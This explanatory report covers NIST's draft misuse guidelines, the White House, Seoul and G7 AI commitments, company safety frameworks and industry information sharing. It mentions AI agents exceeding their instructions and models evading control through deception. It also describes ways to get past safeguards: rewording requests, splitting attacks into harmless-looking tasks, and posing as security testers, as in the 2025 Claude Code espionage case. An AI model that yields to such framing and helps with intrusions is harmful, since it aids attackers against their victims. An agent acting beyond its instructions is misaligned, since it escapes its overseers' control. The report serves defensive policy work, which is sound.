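# Voluntary and mandatory measures against the misuse of general-purpose AI models

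## What counts as misuse, and what makes a measure voluntary or mandatory?

A general-purpose AI model is trained on broad data and can do many tasks, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer. Other companies can build it into their own products. Misuse means deliberately using such a model to cause harm. Governments worry most about cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and sexual images of children or of adults who did not consent. Since 2023, governments and AI companies have drawn up measures against misuse for developers to take. A developer is the organisation that trains a model and first makes it available. Most of these measures began as advice or promises, and a growing number are now law.

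The measures fall mainly on developers for practical reasons. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so there are few developers at the frontier. Developers also know most about how a model works, and they decide how the public first gets access to it.

US guidance uses a narrower term, dual-use foundation model. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of draft guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numerical values set in training) that performs well, or could easily be made to, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public safety. A model still counts if its developer has added protections that stop ordinary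 users from using those abilities.

### Misuse, accidents and models acting against instructions

Suppose a hospital loses access to its patient records. If a criminal used a model to help break into the network, that is misuse. If the hospital's own programmers installed faulty code that a model wrote, the loss was an accident. A more recent possibility is that an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, broke into the network against its instructions while doing an unrelated job for an honest user.

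Bengio and colleagues distinguish malicious use from malfunctions, which include both unreliable output and loss of human control. The two need different remedies. Checking users' identities may stop a criminal, but it does nothing about an agent that malfunctions while a hospital administrator is using it. NIST limited its guidelines to deliberate misuse for the public-safety harms above, excluding accidents. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a US advocacy group, accepted that limit in its comment on the draft but asked NIST to write similar guidelines for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

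Pledges and laws often cover both misuse and loss of human control. The US definition of a dual-use foundation model, for example, includes the ability to evade human control through deception, as well as the ability to help with weapons and cyberattacks.

### A cyberattack as a chain of steps

A criminal who wants to extort money from a company by locking its files has to choose and research a victim, get into its network (perhaps by sending an employee a convincing false email), adapt malicious code to the machines inside, lock the files before anyone notices, and collect a ransom. A model can gather public information about the victim, draft the email and help with the code. Collecting the money still depends on accounts, accomplices and a victim willing to pay. NIST says that, more generally, harm often requires "a chain of tasks, where only a subset benefit from model capabilities".

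Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and attackers linked to states already use general-purpose models in their operations. To judge how much a particular model would help, a developer needs a threat profile, which describes who might misuse the model, for which tasks, how they would do it, and how harm would follow. One ability can require several profiles. For example, a gang that finds software flaws wants money, while a government's hackers may want to spy undetected for years. The profile also affects how reliable the model has to be. A criminal testing code on a private machine can tolerate many failures, but an attack on a closely watched network may have to work on the first attempt.

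Marginal risk is the risk that a new model adds beyond what criminals could already do with ready-made hacking tools, search engines and older models. NIST describes three ways a model might increase the risk of cyberattacks: each attacker makes more attempts, each attempt succeeds more often, or more people become able to try.

In an example from NIST, a model automates a task that takes up 20% of the time an attack requires. Each attack now takes 0.8 of the old time, so an attacker can make 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many attempts in a year. If this kind of crime previously caused harm worth *B* a year, it now causes 1.25*B*, and the marginal risk is the increase, 0.25*B*.

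That calculation assumes that the attacker wastes none of the saved time and that the extra victims are as easy to rob as the earlier ones. NIST warns that the figure could be too high, because new targets may be harder to rob, or too low, because easier attacks may attract new criminals. For a rare catastrophe, such as a single attack on a power grid, NIST instead suggests multiplying the damage by the increase in its probability. Estimates of that increase rest largely on expert judgement and a few past cases.

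How much a model adds to a criminal's abilities depends on the baseline, meaning the help already available. If a rival's model already offers the same help, a new model may add almost nothing by this measure. Yet a series of releases that each add a little can leave the criminal far better equipped than before the first one.

A developer can reduce the risk with safeguards, which are technical or procedural barriers to misuse. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter questions and answers, or restrict certain features to users it has checked. The risk that remains is called the residual risk. If safeguards kept four out of five criminals in the example from getting any help, and the fifth still got full help, the added harm would fall from 0.25*B* to 0.05*B*. The effect of real safeguards is rarely known this precisely. Refusal training in particular is brittle, because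 a user can often get the answer by rewording the question or breaking it into innocent-looking parts.

### Access through a service and access to the weights

Most people use the leading models through a service that runs on computers controlled by the developer or a business partner. The company can therefore look for signs of misuse, suspend an account, tighten a filter overnight or restore an earlier version of the model. NIST treats this last step, called a rollback, as one possible response when a deployed model turns out to pose an extreme risk.

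The position changes when a developer publishes a model's weights, the parameters that make it work, because anyone can then download the model, run it on private machines and modify it. The criminal in the example could retrain the model until it stopped refusing, and no company would see the requests. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall open weights after release. They also credit open models with large benefits for research and business, especially for people with few resources. A platform that hosts modified copies can take down those made for abuse, but not the copies people have already downloaded.

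A developer can combine the two forms of access by offering a service first and publishing the weights once it has seen how people use the model. Thieves can also make the weights available without the developer's consent, so measures against misuse usually include security for unreleased weights.

### How binding a measure is

Measures against misuse differ in what happens to a developer that ignores them. NIST calls its guidelines on managing misuse risk voluntary, and a developer that disregards them breaks neither a promise nor a law. NIST published the second draft in January 2025 and took comments until 15 March. As of December 2025, Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* listed no final version.

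A public pledge goes further because customers, employees and journalists can compare the company's conduct with what it promised, but breaking the pledge carries no penalty of its own. The best-known example is the set of commitments that AI companies made at the White House in 2023.

Some codes of practice are tied to a law. In the European Union, the AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a separate code, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. Signing the code is optional, but the duties apply whether or not a company signs. A company that signs can point to the code as evidence that it complies, while one that refuses, as Meta did, has to show compliance by other means.

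Governments can also attach conditions to what they buy. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to include political neutrality terms in their contracts for language models, and to make the supplier pay for removing the model if the agency ended the contract over a breach. Political neutrality has little to do with misuse, but an agency could require safeguards against misuse in the same way. Such conditions apply only to developers that want the contract.

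A law with penalties binds every company within its scope, whether or not the company agreed to it. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the largest developers must publish a safety framework, which sets out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

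Whether a measure is legally binding is a poor guide to how demanding it is. For example, a company can voluntarily promise to withhold a dangerous model altogether, while a statute may require only that it publish a document.

### The White House commitments of 2023

The White House secured voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI on 21 July 2023. Eight more companies joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

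The full text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight promises. Four bear directly on misuse by criminals or hostile states. The companies undertook to

- test new models by attacking them as a hostile user would (red-teaming), with attention to biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks;
- work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards;
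- protect unreleased weights against hackers and disloyal staff;
- reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses.

The other promises concern marking AI-generated sound and images, publishing reports on what models can and cannot do, researching harms such as discrimination, and using AI for problems such as cancer and climate change. Marking images may help people recognise a fake, though it does not stop anyone from making one.

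The government's public summary of the commitments was firmer on information sharing than the text itself. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the fact sheet issued with the July announcement, the companies "commit to sharing information" across the industry and with governments. In the text, they promised to set up or join a forum that "can facilitate" such sharing. A company could keep that promise by joining the forum and sharing very little. The text contains no promise about board oversight, and none to delay, limit or withdraw a model that testing shows to be dangerous.

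The July text was also narrow in scope. Its promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. A company behind the leaders could therefore release its best model yet without having promised to test it. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September text for the second group of signatories, instead compared a new model with the company's own most advanced one. This extended the promises to companies behind the leaders, but still excluded new models weaker than a company's existing best. The September text also made information sharing subject to privacy law and the company's contracts.

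*Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, an early commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, observed that the companies already tested their models before release, and that the pledge did not specify what the testing would consist of or who would do it. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

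### How a promise can acquire legal force

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences even if no statute mentions it. US consumer law forbids companies to deceive their customers, and the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, can act against a false claim that would matter to a reasonable buyer. If a developer advertises that it checks the identity of everyone who uses its advanced hacking features but checks nobody, that claim can be illegal even if no law required the checks.

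Investors have similar protection. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, penalised two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. Neither case involved misuse, but the same rule would apply to a developer that misled shareholders about its safeguards. The rule becomes more relevant as developers sell shares to the public. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* in September 2026 that Anthropic had issued a prospectus for its first share sale. US law holds a company liable for important misstatements in a prospectus.

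This route is limited in three ways. A claim must be specific enough to be false, and a promise to "work toward information sharing" is hardly that specific. A company that openly drops a promise is usually not deceiving anyone after that. And even when a claim is deceptive, an agency has to choose to bring a case.

Lawmakers can close some of these gaps by making developers' promises legally binding. California, for example, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so the state enforces rules written largely by the companies.

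### The main dates

The White House commitments date from July and September 2023. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks. Binding duties for general-purpose models took effect in the European Union on 2 August 2025 and in California on 1 January 2026, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of such models on 2 August 2026. On 29 September 2026, six US companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" in the accord's name simply means AI. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House is considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. In December, the signatories agreed to hire external auditors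 by the end of the year, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

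## What do the guidelines ask developers to do?

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) is the most detailed US government guidance on misuse. More than 70 experts from companies, universities and civil society commented on the first draft, released in July 2024, according to *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST's notice announcing the second draft. There is no final version yet, so the second draft is still the fullest account of what NIST recommends.

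NIST sets developers seven objectives:

1. identify potential misuse risk;
2. plan how to manage it;
3. protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary;
4. measure the risk;
5. mitigate the risk before release;
6. monitor and respond to misuse;
7. disclose how the company manages the risk.

For each objective, NIST lists practices, advice on carrying them out, and records that would show whether a developer had done so. Developers can use other practices, but NIST suggests that they keep similar records and explain why their approach works at least as well. NIST expects developers to return to earlier steps as they learn more, and warns that even following every practice does not guarantee that they will prevent misuse.

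To illustrate the first four objectives, suppose a company plans to train a model called Heron that will write, test and repair software, and to offer it through a service.

### Forecasting what the model will be able to do

NIST wants the work to start before training. Heron's developer would first study proxy models, which are models already in use that Heron is likely to resemble. It would find out how often people misuse them, how much they help with harmful tasks, and how well their safeguards have held up. Weaker models are informative too, because if one already helps criminals, Heron probably will as well. The developer would then forecast Heron's abilities, adjusting for known differences such as a larger training budget. If the forecast is uncertain and includes dangerous abilities, NIST recommends more frequent tests during training and a wider set of planned safeguards.

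The next step is to write threat profiles, which for Heron might include a ransom gang that buys ready-made tools and government hackers who write their own. NIST advises identifying what currently limits each group. Previously unknown software flaws, for example, are expensive to find, as their price on the grey market shows. A model that found them cheaply would remove an obstacle for many criminals. It might also make small targets worth attacking, if expert hackers now ignore them because the returns are too low.

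For chemical and biological weapons, NIST suggests distinguishing states from three kinds of non-state actor: an organised violent group with some money, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. Developers are unlikely to know much about these actors' plans, so NIST recommends that they get help from government agencies, which hold secret information about threats and past incidents.

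The developer then estimates the risk for each profile. The earlier calculation dealt only with attackers who save time. If a model also raises the success rate or brings in new attackers, the effects multiply. Suppose the developer expects Heron to let each gang attempt 1.25 times as many attacks, to raise the success rate from 4% to 5% (another factor of 1.25), and to increase the number of gangs by 10%. If the harm per successful attack stays the same, total harm becomes

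1.25 × 1.25 × 1.1 ≈ 1.72

times the baseline *B*, and the marginal risk is about 0.72*B*. None of the three increases is above 25%, yet together they raise the harm by 72%. A developer that considered only the largest effect would underestimate the risk badly.

These figures are invented, and a real developer would struggle to find good ones. NIST acknowledges that there is no agreed way to model the risk. Where data are poor, it suggests combining estimates from several independent experts. It also recommends comparing past forecasts with what happened after similar models were released. That comparison could show whether a developer's estimates tend to be too high or too low, but only if the developer recorded them.

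### Matching safeguards to abilities

Under the second objective, the developer decides in advance which safeguards each dangerous ability would require, how it will pay for them, and what it will do if they prove inadequate. Heron might plan, for example, that if the model can find serious flaws in common operating systems, only verified security teams will be able to use that ability at first. Building a system to verify those teams takes months, so a company that discovers the need for one a week before launch will be under pressure to release the model without it.

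NIST groups the available safeguards roughly as follows:

- **Training.** The developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, teach the model to refuse harmful requests, and try to make those refusals harder to undo by further training.
- **Detection.** Automatic filters can flag suspicious requests and answers, with people checking the difficult cases.
- **Access.** The developer can limit powerful features to trusted users, or begin with a small audience and widen it gradually.
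- **Work with others.** A developer can help software makers fix flaws, or help companies that sell synthetic DNA to recognise dangerous orders.
- **Changes to development.** If nothing else is adequate, the developer can alter or delay the project.

According to NIST, these safeguards vary widely in how well they work, and some reduce users' privacy or make legitimate research harder. A developer should therefore have evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it.

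The right safeguard also depends on how many legitimate uses an ability has. For biology and chemistry, NIST suggests three levels of access. Summarising research papers has many legitimate uses and some potential for misuse, so an identity check and basic monitoring may be enough. Because troubleshooting laboratory experiments could do more harm, the developer might also check that the user works for a genuine institution. Advice on spreading a harmful agent has almost no legitimate use, so access should be highly restricted.

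Heron's abilities are harder to sort in this way. A security engineer and a criminal may submit the same code and ask the model to find its flaws, and the criminal can claim to be repairing it. Filters strict enough to stop every criminal would block many engineers too. NIST therefore suggests giving defenders early access, so that they can find and repair flaws before attackers get the model. The benefit depends on how quickly organisations install the repairs. Many are slow, and some old systems no longer receive security updates.

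### Protecting the weights

If thieves copied Heron's weights, every safeguard that depended on the service would fail at once. In its third objective, NIST therefore asks the developer to consider who would want the weights, how skilled those people are, and whether an employee might help them. The developer can also hire specialists to try to break into its systems.

Recommended protections include limiting how many staff can access the model's weights, requiring two people to approve that access, and monitoring for large data transfers. The guidelines also ask developers to guard against extraction attacks, in which an outsider reconstructs part of a model by sending it many carefully chosen questions.

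In one of its stricter recommendations, NIST says that if a model's safety depends on keeping it secret, the company should develop it only once the risk of theft is low enough. If that risk later rises, the company should change or halt development until the risk is under control.

The words "if necessary" are important in this objective because security costs money and slows research. NIST notes that basic access restrictions and identity checks can manage many chemical and biological risks by keeping out unskilled users. The highest level of security may be unnecessary unless the threat profile includes well-resourced attackers. Heron's developer has less room to economise on security, because the people most likely to misuse a hacking tool already know how to break into computer systems. NIST advises developers of such models to consider whether their security would stop every group in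 their threat profiles, including states. If the company intends to publish the weights anyway, the only benefit of protecting them from theft is that it can still decide not to release them.

### Testing the model

The fourth objective has two parts: finding out what the model can do, and finding out whether anyone can get past its safeguards.

NIST recommends testing a model during training, after training, and again once it is part of a product. Cheap automatic tests come first. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for instance, Heron would have to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer and retrieve hidden text. Exercises taken from hacking competitions are designed to be solvable, so a high score is not direct evidence that Heron could attack a real company. The scores are more useful for comparing models. If Heron does worse than models already on the market, it is unlikely to be much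 better than they are at finding real flaws.

If Heron does well, the developer moves on to harder and more expensive tests. It can have the model search real software for flaws, or attack a simulated company network cut off from the internet. It can also run an uplift study, which compares how people do on the same task with and without the model. Suppose 9 of 30 beginners succeed with Heron and 3 of 30 succeed without it. The measured uplift is 20 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 40 points. Narrowing that range would require many more participants.

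Weak performance by a model is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to improve it. NIST asks testers to refine their prompts, give the model suitable tools and, where appropriate, train it further, because criminals may do the same. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. If Heron succeeds at a task in one try out of ten, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A gang testing attack code on its own machines can try 20 times, so a developer that reported only the 10% figure would understate the danger.

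Two other problems can distort the results. If the answers to a test were in Heron's training data, the score may reflect recall rather than skill. A narrow set of tests can also miss a dangerous ability. For example, skill at finding bugs in how a program handles memory is weak evidence of skill at finding design flaws in a login system.

Some abilities are too dangerous to test directly. NIST suggests substitutes, such as measuring whether a model helps someone make a harmless biological agent with properties similar to those of a dangerous one. Testers can also assess single steps of a longer process, because a model that fails at one essential step is unlikely to complete the whole process.

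### Attacking the safeguards

Once the safeguards are in place, NIST asks the developer to have a red team try to get past them. Heron's red team might have two weeks to make the model produce code that breaks into a test network, for example by presenting each request as defensive work. NIST recommends a clear goal, a measure of success, and team members with relevant expertise and no reason to want the test to fail.

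The practice task should be at least as easy as the real crime. If skilled people cannot get Heron to help with the easier task, a criminal will probably fail at the harder one. If the practice task were harder than the crime, the developer would learn very little from skilled people failing at it.

A red team usually has less time than a determined attacker. NIST suggests making up for this by giving the team extra access to the model or dividing a complex task into parts. The team should know at least as much about the system as an attacker could learn. The developer may also need to waive its terms of service and promise not to sue, since the testers will do things its rules normally forbid.

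Testing Heron with and without safeguards shows how much the safeguards contribute. If the unprotected model completes 60% of the attack tasks and the protected one completes 6%, the safeguards reduced successes by 90% in that test. The developer still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The last three objectives cover that decision, the response to misuse after release, and what the developer tells others.

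### What commenters wanted changed

Much of the criticism of the drafts concerned their scope. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) wanted the first draft extended to everyone involved in building and deploying AI. In the second draft, NIST added advice for cloud companies, websites that host models, app stores, outside evaluators and others, though developers remained the main audience. SIIA also asked NIST to acknowledge scientific limits and to align its advice with standards elsewhere. The second draft discusses the limits at length but does less on consistency, suggesting only that developers consider aligning their public reports with the White House, G7 and Seoul commitments.

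NIST said that it had revised the guidelines so that developers of open models could apply them in proportion to the risk. It also put more emphasis on marginal risk, which tends to favour open release when similar models are already available. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open AI, reported that NIST adopted many of its recommendations.

In its response to the first draft, IAPS, a US think tank, proposed ordering the objectives by the stages of a model's life, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. NIST kept a list of seven objectives, but the second draft includes a diagram that assigns each objective to a stage.

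The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) called for a way to report misuse after release and for attention to networks of AI agents, in which misuse of one agent could spread to others. The second draft asks developers to share verified reports of misuse with incident databases and other companies, but none of its practices deals with networks of agents.

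Comments on the second draft have had no visible effect, because NIST has not published a third. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a US digital rights group, pointed out that the guidelines do not help developers prevent bias or unlawful discrimination. NIST refers developers to its general AI risk framework for harms outside the guidelines' scope. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed the added detail on timing but requested five changes, the first on risk thresholds. The lack of such thresholds is the largest gap in the guidelines. NIST tells Heron's developer how to estimate the risk but leaves the company to decide what level is acceptable.

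### What NIST has published since

The US AI Safety Institute, which wrote the guidelines, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026. The latest name follows the federal government's decision to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", which *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) describes.

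NIST's later publications develop parts of the guidelines without replacing them. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft on automatic testing, open for comment until 31 March 2026. *New Report* introduced another publication, on the statistics of such tests. Both publications would help Heron's developer with the fourth objective, but neither is specifically about misuse.

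In October 2026 the centre and two US security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that exceed their instructions. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) excludes cases where an attacker instructed the agent. Some of the recommended controls, such as limiting an agent's network access and being able to shut it down quickly, would still be useful against misuse.

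Guidance on responding to misuse may come next. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 people that covered harm from misuse and malfunctions. NIST's plans include updating its general advice on cybersecurity incidents and improving information sharing about AI incidents.

Britain is also relying on voluntary practices. The AI Security Institute, the UK government's AI testing body, wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to mandate requirements. It hopes to work with companies to develop best practice that could later inform formal standards.

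### Company safety frameworks

Many developers have set the thresholds that NIST left out. A typical safety framework lists the security measures and safeguards required if a model has a dangerous ability or is close to having one. The company commits to stopping if it cannot put those protections in place.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies as they stood in December 2025. All twelve included safeguards for released models, and eleven included security for model weights. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven committed the company to bringing out a model's full abilities during tests, which is necessary to trust a result that shows weak abilities.

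One of Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons, for example, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. A higher one concerns substantial help to a state's weapons programme. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches High capability, and also during development for one that reaches Critical. Microsoft uses four levels, from low to critical.

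Companies also measure added risk against different baselines, which can change the result. NIST recommends comparing a new model with whatever criminals can already use, including other AI models. OpenAI's High threshold for biology uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, and Google DeepMind's uses a world without generative AI. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

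Suppose a later version of Heron helps beginners with biology, but a rival's model already does so almost as well. The new Heron's marginal risk may be small under NIST's method. It could still cross the threshold under OpenAI's method, because beginners had no such help in 2021. This fixed baseline prevents a series of small increases in risk from adding up unnoticed. But it may also require costly safeguards on a model that criminals could easily do without.

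Most of the thresholds METR quotes are written in words, so the company has to judge whether a model has "significantly" helped someone. xAI and Magic rely more on numerical test scores. Outsiders can check a score more easily than a judgement, but a model can pass or fail a test for reasons that have little to do with real danger.

The frameworks and the NIST guidelines also cover different harms. Most frameworks address biological weapons and cyberattacks. Many also address models that speed up AI research or escape control, two risks that NIST left out. In METR's list of the main threats, only Cohere's framework names child sexual exploitation. Other companies may deal with it in their rules for users, but those rules usually lack the thresholds and stopping conditions that a safety framework provides.

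### The Seoul commitments and other shared guidance

Some companies had published frameworks before governments took up the idea. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more had joined by December 2025. They promised to assess risks before releasing a model and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

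The White House commitments had contained no such promise. But each company set its own thresholds, so a company with a high tolerance for risk could easily keep the promise. The signatories also promised to explain publicly how they were carrying out the commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

The G7 countries published a code of conduct in October 2023 that lists eleven actions for developers of advanced AI. It recommends internal and independent testing, security for model weights, and work towards sharing information about incidents. It also covers matters outside misuse, such as labelling AI-generated content and protecting personal data.

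The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, offers more technical guidance. Its 2025 report *Frontier Mitigations* describes ways to remove dangerous abilities from a model, to train it to refuse, to detect and stop misuse, and to control access. These largely match the safeguards on NIST's list. A year later, GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* identified five practices then in use: filtering training data, further training, monitoring, access control and tests before release. All five appear in NIST's 2025 draft, so the main tools have changed little even though models have become far more capable.

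The table compares the main documents. "Work towards" means that companies commit to making progress on a practice but have no fixed duty to carry it out.

| Practice | White House (2023) | G7 code (2023) | Seoul (2024) | NIST draft (2025) | Twelve company frameworks (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 say when or how often |
| Weight security | Yes | Yes | Yes | If necessary | 11 of 12 |
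| Information sharing | Work towards | Work towards | Work towards | Yes | Not counted by METR |
| Board oversight | No | No | No | No | Some |
| External checks | Outside red-teaming | Independent testing | As appropriate | Encouraged | Some |
| Delay or withdrawal | No | General principle only | Withhold in extreme cases | Yes | 9 can halt a release |

Testing and security have the widest support. Board oversight appears in none of the four shared documents, although the Seoul signatories promised to assign internal responsibility for safety. External checks are common but loosely defined, so a company can invite outsiders to test a model without giving them any say over its release.

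### Which measures experts favoured

The number of documents that include a measure does not show whether it works. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked 76 experts to judge 27 measures drawn from earlier research. The experts worked on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They considered many of the measures effective and technically feasible.

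Three measures stood out in the survey: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, having third parties audit models before release, and assessing risks before release. More than 60% of the experts agreed that these measures would be effective in each of the four areas of risk covered, and more than 40% included them in their preferred combination of measures.

This survey collected opinions in 2024, before most companies had published a safety framework and before binding duties for general-purpose models took effect in Europe or California. It did not test whether any of the measures reduced harm. Its questions also covered more than misuse, and an audit that uncovers discrimination may be worse at predicting how a criminal will use a model.

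The experts' preferences differ from what companies had promised by then. Risk assessment before release was already standard in the pledges, but the White House and Seoul signatories had promised only to work towards information sharing, and neither group had promised to let an independent auditor examine every new model before release.

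## Who should be told about misuse, and how fast?

Suppose Heron's developer discovers a ransom gang using the model to break into hospitals. The hospitals need to know at once so they can shut the gang out. Rival developers need to know what to look for, because a gang that loses access to one model can try another. Police may want to investigate, and companies that have built products on Heron may find the same gang among their own customers. The public has little need for the technical details but has an interest in knowing whether the safeguards work. An outside researcher may have been the first to spot the weakness in those safeguards, and would have needed a safe way to tell the developer.

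One document cannot serve everyone who should be told about misuse, because a warning precise enough to help a rival developer block the group responsible may contain customers' data or a working method of attack. A report that is safe to publish is usually too vague to help anyone do this.

### Reports to the public

A transparency report describes a model's risks and how its developer manages them. NIST recommends updating it regularly, for example with each major version. It would give the methods and results of tests before and after release, the safeguards, the criteria for filtering training data, and how the company decides whether to release a model. An outside expert could then check whether the tests support the company's conclusions. NIST advises leaving out anything that would endanger the public or make a safeguard useless. For example, Heron's developer could publish the share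 of attacks its filters stopped, but not the wording of those that got through.

The California Legislature's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires less detail. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. By the time they release a model, they must publish basic facts such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same disclosures.

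These reports are due when a model is released, so they can cover how it performed in tests but not how criminals later used it. Neither law requires a developer to tell the public about misuse after release.

### Warnings to firms that build on the model

A company that builds Heron into its own product sees what its users ask for, while Heron's developer may see only traffic from one large customer. NIST therefore recommends that developers share threat profiles with these companies and tell them how to manage misuse. Developers should also ask the businesses that distribute a model to watch for misuse and report what they find.

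Heron's developer might warn the company that the model's refusals fail when a user splits an attack into small coding tasks, and advise it to review each customer's requests together. The developer would probably keep the exact settings of its own filters secret, because each extra recipient could leak them. The company, in turn, may have promised its customers not to share their conversations. For open-weight models, whose use the developer cannot monitor, NIST suggests giving people a way to report misuse and working with the platforms that host copies.

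### Protection for outside researchers

A researcher who tests whether Heron will write attack code may be breaking the developer's terms of service. The developer could close the researcher's account or sue. Because of this risk, some researchers will keep quiet about a weakness they find, and others will publish it without warning the developer first.

NIST recommends that developers publish two policies. A vulnerability disclosure policy explains how to report a flaw to the developer, how to share it with the public, and how the developer will respond. A safe harbour policy promises that the developer will not sue researchers or restrict their accounts if they act in good faith and follow the disclosure policy. NIST also suggests paying bounties for flaws, giving vetted researchers access to model versions with fewer safeguards, and dealing promptly with concerns from employees, contractors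 and the public.

A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it, so it cannot excuse a researcher who breaks into somebody else's computer. According to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), President Trump directed the attorney general in June 2026 to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI for illegal hacking. Researchers who study sexual images of children also risk prosecution, because producing the evidence can itself be a crime.

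Bounties also work less well for models than for ordinary software, where the maker can usually fix a reported bug with one repair. A model developer that blocks one wording of a harmful request may find that another wording works, and that the original still works on rivals' models. The finding is much more useful if the developer shares it with them.

### Sharing among competitors

In 2023 the White House signatories promised to set up or join a forum for exchanging such information, and the Frontier Model Forum has taken on that role. According to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum spent about a year working out with its members' experts and lawyers what they could share voluntarily. Every member signed the resulting agreement in March 2025.

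The agreement covers weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, weaknesses include poisoned training data and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Threats are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it, and members can share details of the people and methods behind them. The capabilities include helping with weapons of mass destruction, helping with cyberattacks, and acting autonomously.

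If Heron's developer found a sentence that switched off the model's refusals, it could send the sentence to the other members of the Frontier Model Forum, who could test it that day and repair their own models before it spread. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety procedures, and that this has helped them. Outsiders can do little to check the benefit because the exchanges are private.

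The agreement also doesn't cover every developer. In testimony to a congressional subcommittee, the Forum's executive director listed six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). The list does not include France's Mistral, any Chinese developer, or SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. A gang banned by all six members could still use a non-member's services or download an open model.

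### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state and confirms that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

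The group's operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They divided the attack into small jobs that each looked harmless. Claude then did 80 to 90% of the work, from searching for weak points to sorting stolen data. It made mistakes, sometimes reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

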